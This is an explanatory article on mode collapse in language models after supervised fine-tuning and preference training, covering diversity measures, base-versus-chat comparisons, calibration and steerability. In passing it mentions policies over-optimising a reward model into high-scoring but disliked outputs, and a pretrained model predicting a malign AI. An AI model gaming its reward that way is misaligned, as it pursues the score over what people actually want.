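# Mode collapse in language models trained with human feedback, and the use of pretraining data and weight averaging against it

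## What does it mean for a language model to collapse onto a few answers?

Mode collapse occurs when a language model's output concentrates on a few responses, or a few patterns of response, although many others would be acceptable. It is clearest with open requests. A chatbot asked for a joke in twenty new conversations may keep giving the same two or three, and *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* repeats the common observation that ChatGPT seems to have only a handful. The models that developers build chatbots from give much more varied answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through their training, drawing sixteen answers to each prompt. They estimate that these were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers for the starting model and about 1.8 for the finished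 models.

Much of the training in between consists of imitating good answers and of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to give answers that score highly with a second model, which is fitted to people's comparisons of answers. The usual reference point is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022 and whose methods ChatGPT inherited. InstructGPT's training also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning and used a running average of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Either addition might plausibly limit how much the model's answers narrow, though OpenAI didn't give variety as the reason for either.

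### Sampling, entropy and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end. This drawing is sampling. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

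π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The model assigns a probability to every possible response without listing them. These probabilities make up its output distribution. If a user asks the same question twice and gets two different answers, the model sampled both from the same distribution.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. Suppose a model asked to name a colour only ever replies "blue", "red", "green" or "yellow". If the four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which answer came up. If "blue" has a probability of 97 percent and the others 1 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. All four answers are still possible, but a user who asks ten times has a 74 percent chance of seeing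 only "blue".

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a related quantity that is easier to picture than bits, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same. This chance is 25 percent for the even split and 94 percent for the lopsided one. One divided by this chance gives an effective number of choices, which is 4 for the even split and about 1.06 for the lopsided one.

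Temperature is a setting that a user or developer can change after training. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. At T = 2, the lopsided colour distribution becomes roughly 77 percent "blue" and 8 percent for each of the others, and its entropy rises to about 1.15 bits.

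Raising the temperature also makes every unsuitable token more likely, at every step of a long answer, and it does little once a distribution is extreme. If the three rival colours each have a one-in-a-million chance, T = 2 raises each only to about one in a thousand. Temperature can still help in some cases, as in the colour example, so the web essay *Generative AI mode collapse* overstates the problem when it calls the setting useless after preference training. But Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Verine and others in which temperature could not recover the variety that training had removed.

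### From base model to chatbot

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It adjusts the model's weights to give higher probability to each token that actually comes next in a large corpus, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Because many different people wrote the corpus, a base model has to spread its probability over many continuations to predict it well.

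Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same kind of loss but changes the text, so the model learns to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

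The reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To train it, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. For each pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores therefore stands for the odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. A difference of zero means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 2 about 88 percent. The absolute level of the scores carries no information.

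In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a response to a prompt (InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts here), the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely, while limiting how far any one update can go. The basic RLHF objective is to find the policy π that maximises

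E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy samples for it. E is the average over these prompts and responses, and the second term is also averaged over prompts. The reference model is π_ref, which in InstructGPT is the SFT model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all responses of π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), which is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy departs from the reference. The second term is called the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets its strength. InstructGPT's full objective also includes a term, weighted by γ, that rewards predicting pretraining text. When γ is zero, the full objective reduces to the one above.

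Suppose the reference model gives each of the four colours 25 percent and the policy moves to 97 percent "blue". The divergence is 1.76 bits, or 1.22 in the natural logarithms that training code normally uses. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set β to 0.05 in their own training runs, which would make the penalty for this move about 0.06 units of reward. If the reward keeps the scale on which the reward model learned it, 0.06 is the gap between two answers that people would prefer 51.5 to 48.5. The penalty for nearly abandoning three of the four answers is therefore small.

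Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. In theory it has the same optimal policy as the objective above.

Current recipes are longer. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training, usually including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks answers in mathematics or code without human ratings. Some recipes also omit the KL penalty. The Olmo 3 chat models, for example, go through SFT, then DPO, then a stage of verifiable rewards with no KL penalty.

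### What counts as collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. A mode is a peak of a distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that a collapsed generator produces samples from only some of the peaks in its data. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, with the generator producing many images with the same colours or textures, for example, or several views of one dog. In a small demonstration in the tutorial, the generator produced samples from one peak at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject them. RLHF has no such contest between two networks, so language-model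 researchers use the term only to describe the symptom.

A definition of collapse needs a standard for how much answers should vary, because low entropy is sometimes correct. A model should name Paris every time it is asked for the capital of France. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses validity as the standard, so a collapsed policy is one that favours a small set of high-reward responses and suppresses others that are just as good. Skobelev and colleagues compare the model with a target distribution, such as the answers that real people gave to a survey. They divide the chance that two of the model's answers match by the same chance for the target. A ratio above 1 means collapse, and a ratio below 1 means too much spread. If people name the four colours equally often, the model that says "blue" 97 percent of the time scores about 3.8. If 97 percent of people also say "blue", it scores exactly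 1. They found both collapse and excess spread among the four chat models they tested, which started between 0.74 and 1.64 on a set of programming problems with human solutions.

The definition is exact where a target exists. Jokes, stories and advice have no target, so which answers are "acceptable" remains a judgement. Sometimes it is even unclear whether more varied answers are better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) considers an assistant that is 90 percent sure the answer to a question is "yes". Always replying "probably" serves the user better than replying "yes" nine times in ten and "no" the tenth, although the second policy has higher entropy. With the gender balance of invented characters, however, people care about the spread itself.

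Collapse is a property of the model's distribution of answers, so an evaluator has to sample several answers and compare them to detect it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how a collapsing training run can look healthy throughout, as reward rises, the divergence from the reference model settles, and each output scores well by itself.

Measured diversity also depends on which answers researchers compare. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored the 16 responses to each prompt as a set, then averaged the scores over the prompts. For across-input diversity, they took one response from each prompt and scored those 500 as a single set. The two measures can differ. A model might have only one poem about the sea and a very different one about railways, and so vary across prompts but not within them. Or it might write a new poem every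 time but make them all rhyme, whatever the user asked for, a habit that *Generative AI mode collapse* reports. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, RLHF cut per-input diversity substantially and across-input diversity less. "Mode collapse" normally refers to a loss of per-input diversity.

### Three problems that resemble it

Mode collapse is most likely to be confused with "model collapse". *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made that term prominent. Model collapse happens over generations, when new models train on text that earlier models wrote, whereas mode collapse can happen to one model in one round of training on entirely human data. Even specialists confuse the two terms, as the study with the joke anecdote shows, since it also appears as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*,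 with nearly the same abstract.

Mode collapse overlaps with some definitions of "model collapse", a term with no single meaning. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions, among them shrinking variance and the disappearance of modes. Even in model collapse, though, loss of variety and loss of quality are separable. In one standard example, a researcher fits a bell curve to some data, draws a fresh sample from the curve, fits a new curve to that sample, and repeats the process. The spread shrinks towards zero and the error grows without limit, but the error grows because the centre of the curve drifts away, not because the spread shrinks. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming forecasts assume that developers discard all earlier data at each generation, which they do not.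 The evidence since then is mixed. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a single round of pretraining on rephrased text did no visible harm, while textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns like those that model collapse theory predicts.

Over-optimisation of the reward model is a different failure from mode collapse. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised hard enough against it finds responses that score highly but that people would dislike. Casper and colleagues note that without a KL penalty, language models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsense. OpenAI's stated reason for using the penalty in InstructGPT was to limit over-optimisation, not to preserve variety. A collapsed policy, by contrast, may give a very good answer again and again. The two failures often occur together because both result from optimising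 hard for the reward, but a perfect reward model would fix only over-optimisation. Casper and colleagues list mode collapse among the problems that can arise even when the reward accurately reflects human evaluations.

Forgetting is the loss of skills that the base model had. During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall below GPT-3's on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning that training the model to follow human preferences made it worse at other tasks. Such benchmarks score one answer per question, so they don't measure how many different answers a model would give. A model can lose either its skill at translation or the variety of its jokes without losing the other. OpenAI mixed in pretraining text to repair the benchmark scores, but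 their recovery isn't by itself evidence that variety recovered too.

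## How much variety do trained models lose, and when does it matter?

Few benchmarks measure variety. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two machine-learning conferences and found that more than 90 percent judged models on a single or best answer. Researchers who compare several answers have to decide which ones count as different, and that decision can change the result a great deal and sometimes reverses it.

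### Measures of variety

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the steps of a response. It is easy to compute because it doesn't require comparing finished texts, but it treats every choice between tokens alike. A model that opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly" has one bit of entropy at that step, but this variety doesn't help the user. Token entropy can also understate useful variety. Suppose a 100-token story has one point where the plot could go four equally likely ways, and every other token is fully determined. The average is then 0.02 bits per token, which looks like collapse, although the model can write four different stories.

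Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It needs no second model, but it measures only variety in wording. It also falls as texts get longer, because common phrases recur, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that adjusts for the repetition expected by chance.

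Sentence embeddings are meant to get closer to meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two answers by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated, and average it over all pairs of answers. It is hard to know what counts as a high value. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured similarities among responses from 43 open models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.7 therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar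 format, so a similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence that two answers share the same idea.

The Vendi score turns similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For n answers, it starts from the n-by-n table of pairwise similarities, divides every entry by n, and finds the eigenvalues λ of the result, which sum to one. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). Ten identical answers score 1, and ten answers with no similarity score 10. The score is easier to interpret than an average cosine, but any error in the similarities also affects it. For example, if ten answers contain ten different ideas but every pair of embeddings has a similarity of 0.7, the score is only about 3.2.

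Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. It requires answers that a program can check, so it is mainly used for mathematics and code. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 50 percent chance on every problem has the same pass@1 as a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts, the first model reaches 99.9 percent and the second stays at 50. Pass@k is sensitive to useful variety, but it also rises when a model becomes more accurate, and it counts ten successes the same whether they use one method or ten.

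### The same answer in different words

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. The five replies they print are phrased differently, but three suggest Silver Mist or Silvermist, and the other two suggest Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight people given the same request suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

A measure of wording can rank such answers in the wrong order. The replies "Silver Mist would suit her" and "I suggest Silver Mist" give the same name, but six of their seven two-word sequences are distinct, so their distinct-2 is 0.86. If the second reply is instead "Oolong would suit her", the names differ but the sentences share more words, and distinct-2 falls to 0.71.

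The same thing happens in mathematics. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates surface-level diversity from approach-level diversity. Two correct solutions take different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of classical geometry. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 changes only the surface. Seventeen people with engineering-related degrees labeled 80 pairs of solutions, two people to a pair, and the labels agreed 80 percent of the time. The researchers then compared the labels with two standard measures of diversity, one based on two-word sequences and one on embeddings.

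In one example, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but differed in their algebra, while a third used another method with notation similar to one of theirs. Both measures gave the two discriminant solutions a higher diversity score than the pair with different methods but similar notation. Part of the reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever the approach, because they all restate the conditions and set up the same quantities. The median word overlap was 61 percent. When Lee and colleagues paraphrased solutions without changing the approach, small local edits were also enough to push them further apart than pairs with different approaches.

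To test more measures, they had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach, on 469 problems that allow at least three approaches. Its labels matched the human labels 85 percent of the time. The existing measures usually distinguished a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

Training can raise a model's pass rates while reducing the variety of its correct solutions. Lee and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B for 100 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. On a set of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 15.2 to 27.8 percent and pass@32 from 60.3 to 64.4 percent. But the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions, measured on a separate set of problems, fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with a smaller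 fall in variety, from 1.96 to 1.76. The rewards came from checking answers, not from human ratings, so the experiment is evidence about the measures and about reasoning models, and only indirectly about RLHF.

### How much narrower are trained models?

Comparing a trained model with its base model is the clearest way to see what training removed. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the 8 and 70 billion parameter Llama-3.1 base models with four trained versions of each. Three are from the open Tulu project: one after SFT, one after DPO, and one after the full recipe with reinforcement learning. The fourth is Llama-Instruct, Meta's own chat model.

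They first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid replies from each. Each number should come up one time in eleven. The base models came fairly close to this. The trained models were at least roughly ten times further from uniform, and all of them favoured 7. Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. The base models also gave 7 slightly more often than any other number, so training seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. Adjusting the temperature did not remove the problem.

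When asked for ten numbers in one reply, the trained models spread them much more evenly. At the larger size, three of the four were closer to uniform than the base model. But the trained models did this by avoiding repeats, so their sequences weren't random. A truly random sequence of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats, and so did the base models' sequences. The trained models' sequences most often had none.

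Predictability directly hurt the models' results in two games, rock paper scissors and hide and seek with seven hiding places. Their opponent was a program that could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move, so the best defence was to choose at random. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
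|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

By design, the opponent has far more information than any ordinary user. The ranking of the models is still informative, because a model can score well against this opponent only if its probabilities are spread out.

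West and Potts also held small poetry contests, with 15 four-line poems on each of four topics and 720 human comparisons. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but the most preferred poem on only one and the most pleasant on none. Preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four topics are too few to settle much about poetry, but the result is consistent with those from the number and game experiments.

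#### Comparison with people

People are another possible standard. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,100 prompts that should draw many different answers, 100 written for the purpose and 1,000 taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count. To apply this rule at scale, they labelled 1,000 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on them. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79 percent of 100 test pairs according to the main text, but 71 percent according to an appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

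GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Both models are from 2024, and the newest models in the test are from early 2025. Smaller models tended to give more varied answers. Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.66 different answers at 2 billion parameters and 3.03 at 27 billion.

The researchers also compared eight samples from each of three leading models with the answers of eight people, who had helped write the paper, on the 100 purpose-written prompts. The people's answers were more varied. Eight colleagues at one institution probably vary less than the general public, so the real gap may be larger. But the comparison holds a single model to the variety of a group of people, and whether that is the right standard is disputed. The test included no base models, so it can't show how much of the gap came from training after pretraining.

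#### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The largest of these studies, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), gathered 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot use and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. It did not compare their answers with those of base models or people. Sampling was at a temperature of 1 but excluded the least likely tokens, which made up as much as a tenth of the probability at each step, and this removes some variety. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

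Schaeffer and colleagues object to comparing these figures with the similarity of randomly paired answers, which is 0.1 to 0.2, because answers to unrelated questions share no topic. When they analyzed the same models' responses, 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how they identified the ideas. Jiang and colleagues report pairs above that threshold two to three times as often. This leaves some convergence, but much less than the comparison with random pairs implies. The low end of the range between models, 0.71, is about the similarity of answers with different ideas. The current version of the Hivemind paper describes the random pairs as only a reference for the scale.

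The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example, in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had another model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them, but a weaver appeared in only 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images also appeared, such as a glacier and a candle.

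The effective number of labels, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of their shares, was 6.2. This is high for a set in which four answers in five mention a river. Much of the spread came from 132 responses that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86 and the river's share was 85 percent. An effective number is therefore best read together with the share of the most common answer.

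Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. The researchers ran a small crowdsourced pilot to find out, but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

There is strong evidence that trained models concentrate on few answers. The evidence that training caused this comes mainly from comparisons with base models, such as those in the games above and in the Olmo 3 and Kirk measurements. It is much less certain how much less varied models' answers are than people's.

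### Lost calibration

An early sign that preference training distorts a model's probabilities came from multiple-choice questions, which have one right answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the answers to which it gives an 80 percent probability should be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on these questions, but less so after RLHF.

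Poor calibration is closely related to mode collapse but not identical to it. If a model's probability on its most likely answer rises from 60 to 97 percent, its output has become narrower. The model is now overconfident if it is right no more often than before, but the narrowing is justified if it is right 97 percent of the time. Measuring calibration can distinguish these cases when a question has a correct answer, but it can't detect a loss of variety among equally good answers, such as jokes.

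Later work on open models supports this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and SFT use a loss that a model can minimise only by giving accurate probabilities, while DPO does not.

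The usual summary figure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an error of 21 percent for GPT-4o, and 25 percent for Llama-3.1-8B after SFT and DPO. The paper's method, which uses a pretrained model's confidence as a guide, cut these errors to 7 and 5 percent. This kind of overconfidence can therefore be at least partly corrected without retraining the chatbot.

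### What the narrowing costs

The harm from lost variety is easiest to measure in repeated sampling. Developers often draw many solutions to a hard problem, then take a majority vote or let a scoring model pick the best. This works only if the attempts differ. Lee and colleagues tested this by building sets of candidate solutions that were equal in size and expected quality but covered different numbers of approaches. With three different models, sets that covered more approaches gave better results. The benefit depended on the model being able to carry out the alternatives.

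Their training results also show that this drawback is limited. Going from one attempt to 32 added 45 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter base model and 37 after reinforcement learning. The trained model was still ahead at 32 attempts because it started so much higher. A developer who can run only a few attempts would choose the trained model.

Another problem arises when many people use the same model, because each may get a good answer that is the same as everyone else's. Shypula and colleagues cite an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which essays people wrote with the help of an RLHF-trained model were less varied, by embedding-based measures, than essays written with the help of a base model. If different companies' models also converge, as Jiang and colleagues believe, switching chatbots would only partly help. However, their evidence for this convergence is the weakest part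 of their evidence, for the reasons above.

The narrowing extends to opinions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) cites several studies in which training concentrated a model's answers on a single perspective. Most of that work examines default behaviour, meaning what a model answers when the prompt doesn't specify a point of view. A narrow default need not do much harm if users can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest recipes with meat by default, as long as it stops when the user turns out to be vegan. The paper therefore tests whether training also damages steerability, its term for the ability to adapt.

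Dierking and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. The questions covered six value dimensions, such as collectivism to individualism. They trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs per model and method. They used SFT on all three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. At intervals they tested each copy on held-out questions, including some about work and family, which they had left out of training.

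Under SFT, the models came to choose the trained side by default on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The researchers then described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to follow it. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow both sides when told to. The models began highly steerable and became steadily less so under SFT, DPO and RLHF. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made them lose more steerability. When steering failed, the models gave the trained answer whatever the instruction. Steerability lasted longer in free-form answers. Some copies that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but this ability also declined with more training.

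A model might fail such a test because it refuses the instruction or because it can no longer tell which answer the instruction calls for. To separate these causes, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify the answer that matched a given principle. This ability fell along with steerability, and outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures. They then briefly trained the final Llama-3.1 copies, in which both abilities were close to zero, on identification questions alone. Both abilities rose above 90 percent, while the default changed little. Some of the recovery may reflect practice with that kind of prompt, because the identification and steering prompts had similar wording.

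This experiment deliberately trained only on examples favouring the same value. Commercial training mixes many aims, so the near-total losses aren't an estimate of what happens to deployed chatbots. The experiment does show that a collapsed default and a loss of steerability are separate problems, because although they can occur together, steerability can be largely restored while the default stays collapsed.

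### When a narrow distribution is what people want

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, has defended narrow answers from assistants. He argued that a base model imitates the range of things people might write, while an assistant should do what the user asked as well as it can. For a question of fact, that usually means giving one well-hedged answer every time, as in the earlier example of the assistant that always replies "probably". He also pointed out that users of base models commonly turn the temperature down because so many of the outputs are unreasonable otherwise. On this view, low entropy is often the goal of the training. Christiano accepted that it is undesirable for some purposes, and suggested that OpenAI offer both kinds of model.

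Christiano's argument is convincing for factual questions, and it also applies to some requests that look open. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid as the best car to buy in 2023 in all five replies they print, while eight people named eight different cars. Each of those people would probably name the same car if asked again, and a user may reasonably want an adviser to be equally consistent. In medicine or law, a model that changes its advice between conversations would be alarming. But one model advises millions of people, so its consistency makes advice uniform across a population. For dice rolls, names and stories, the argument doesn't support a narrow distribution, since hedging can't replace the missing alternatives.

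Safety is another reason to accept some narrowing. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a pretrained model as a predictor of what text the world would produce after a given prompt. Such a model might predict the output of a malign AI system, so they propose using prompts or fine-tuning to restrict it to safer predictions, such as the work of trustworthy humans. If that is the aim, some of a base model's variety should not be restored. West and Potts make a related concession about their own games, that unpredictable play is mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings, so a model that is bad at it may be safer. Both points concern particular kinds of output or behaviour, and they don't explain why losing harmless variety, such as knowing three jokes instead of thirty, would make a model safer.

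The most substantial objection, from Shypula and colleagues, is that only good outputs should count, because random strings of letters are extremely varied but worthless. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the form of the input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs per task from base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama models. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs are different if their outputs differ on any test. Comparing outputs avoids confusing wording with content, because renaming variables doesn't change what a program returns.

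By the usual embedding measure, preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) were less varied than base models. But when only valid programs earned credit, they scored higher than both base and SFT models, with the reinforcement-learning versions about 2.5 standard deviations above the SFT versions. This comparison is slightly weakened by the paper's pairwise score, which counts a working program and a broken one as a different pair and so doesn't purely measure variety among working programs.

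For code, preference tuning makes good answers less varied. When Shypula and colleagues looked at valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. They still produced more distinct working programs overall because so many more of their programs worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model writes 8 working programs in 32 attempts, 7 of them distinct, and another writes 28 in 32 attempts, 14 of them distinct. The second gives the user twice as many distinct working programs, although half of its working programs are repeats.

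On 100 creative-writing prompts, the preference-tuned models also scored highest when the score included quality. GPT-4.1 mini judged both how good the stories were and how much they overlapped. Because it is a chat model, it may favor the kind of fiction the tested models write, so this evidence is less secure than the results based on running code.

Which figure matters depends on how easily a user can discard bad outputs. Someone who asks a chatbot for five story ideas sees all five, so they are better off with a model whose ideas are mostly usable, even if two are alike. A developer who generates thousands of programs and automatically discards the broken ones can tolerate a high failure rate, but duplicates among the working programs are a bigger problem.

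## Which stage of training removes the variety?

Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can all reduce the variety of a model's answers. How much each one removes depends on its training data and on how much variety the earlier stages left. Many researchers at first blamed RLHF, partly because of widely read observations from 2022 about a model that turned out not to have been trained with RLHF.

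### The case of text-davinci-002

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post by a researcher who writes as janus, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 base model, davinci, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The base model's replies to "Are bugs real?" varied widely, while text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time that there is no one answer. The tuned model often assigned more than 99 percent probability to a single next token.

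The best-known example is a request for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 gave 97 much more probability than other numbers. Small changes to the wording usually left 97 as the most likely answer. A completely different prompt could change it, typically to 33 or 42, and a prompt about rolling a fair die changed it to the highest number. Most of the bias disappeared when janus wrote the request as a Python session, where text-davinci-002 spread its numbers more evenly than davinci did. The same code reduced the bias much less inside a chat-style prompt.

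Some endings also came back after janus altered the text. In these tests janus took the model's most likely answer to a version of the bugs question, changed some words in the middle and let the model continue from there. The continuation fitted the change at first, then usually returned to the original conclusion. After one substantial edit to the second sentence, the answer still ended with the same sentence, word for word, saying that it is up to the individual to decide whether to believe bugs are real. In the post, janus calls such endings "attractors" and reports none in the base model, even at low temperature.

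Raising the temperature didn't restore variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed. At 1.9 they still followed the usual template at first, but soon broke down into nonsense.

The post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", but janus added a correction after several well-informed people said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on samples that people rated highly. This is SFT in form, because the model imitates examples. But choosing the best-rated samples also optimises for human ratings, so the case isn't clear evidence that imitation removes variety either.

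Other researchers then tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the preference for 97 was gone. They also compared both tuned models with code-davinci-002, the base model OpenAI had actually built them from. Over the few prompts they tried, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. One of the original examples also appeared in a base model. In text-davinci-002's versions of a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the narrator kept walking out early. The older base model, davinci, produced a similar exit in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature.

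A critic of this reply objected that next-token entropy can miss repetition of content. A model may have many ways to word each sentence of a story and still end every story with a wedding party. *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributes this behavior to another model trained with RLHF. The objection doesn't apply to random numbers, where a single token is the whole answer, but it matters for stories and poems. The critic had found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than those of text-davinci-002. The researchers behind the reply had tried using embeddings to compare whole answers, but gave up because the embeddings put similar answers far apart.

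More recent work supports the objection. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories become less varied in their emotional arcs and openings even when developers use training methods designed to preserve diversity. Those methods have usually been judged by wording or embeddings.

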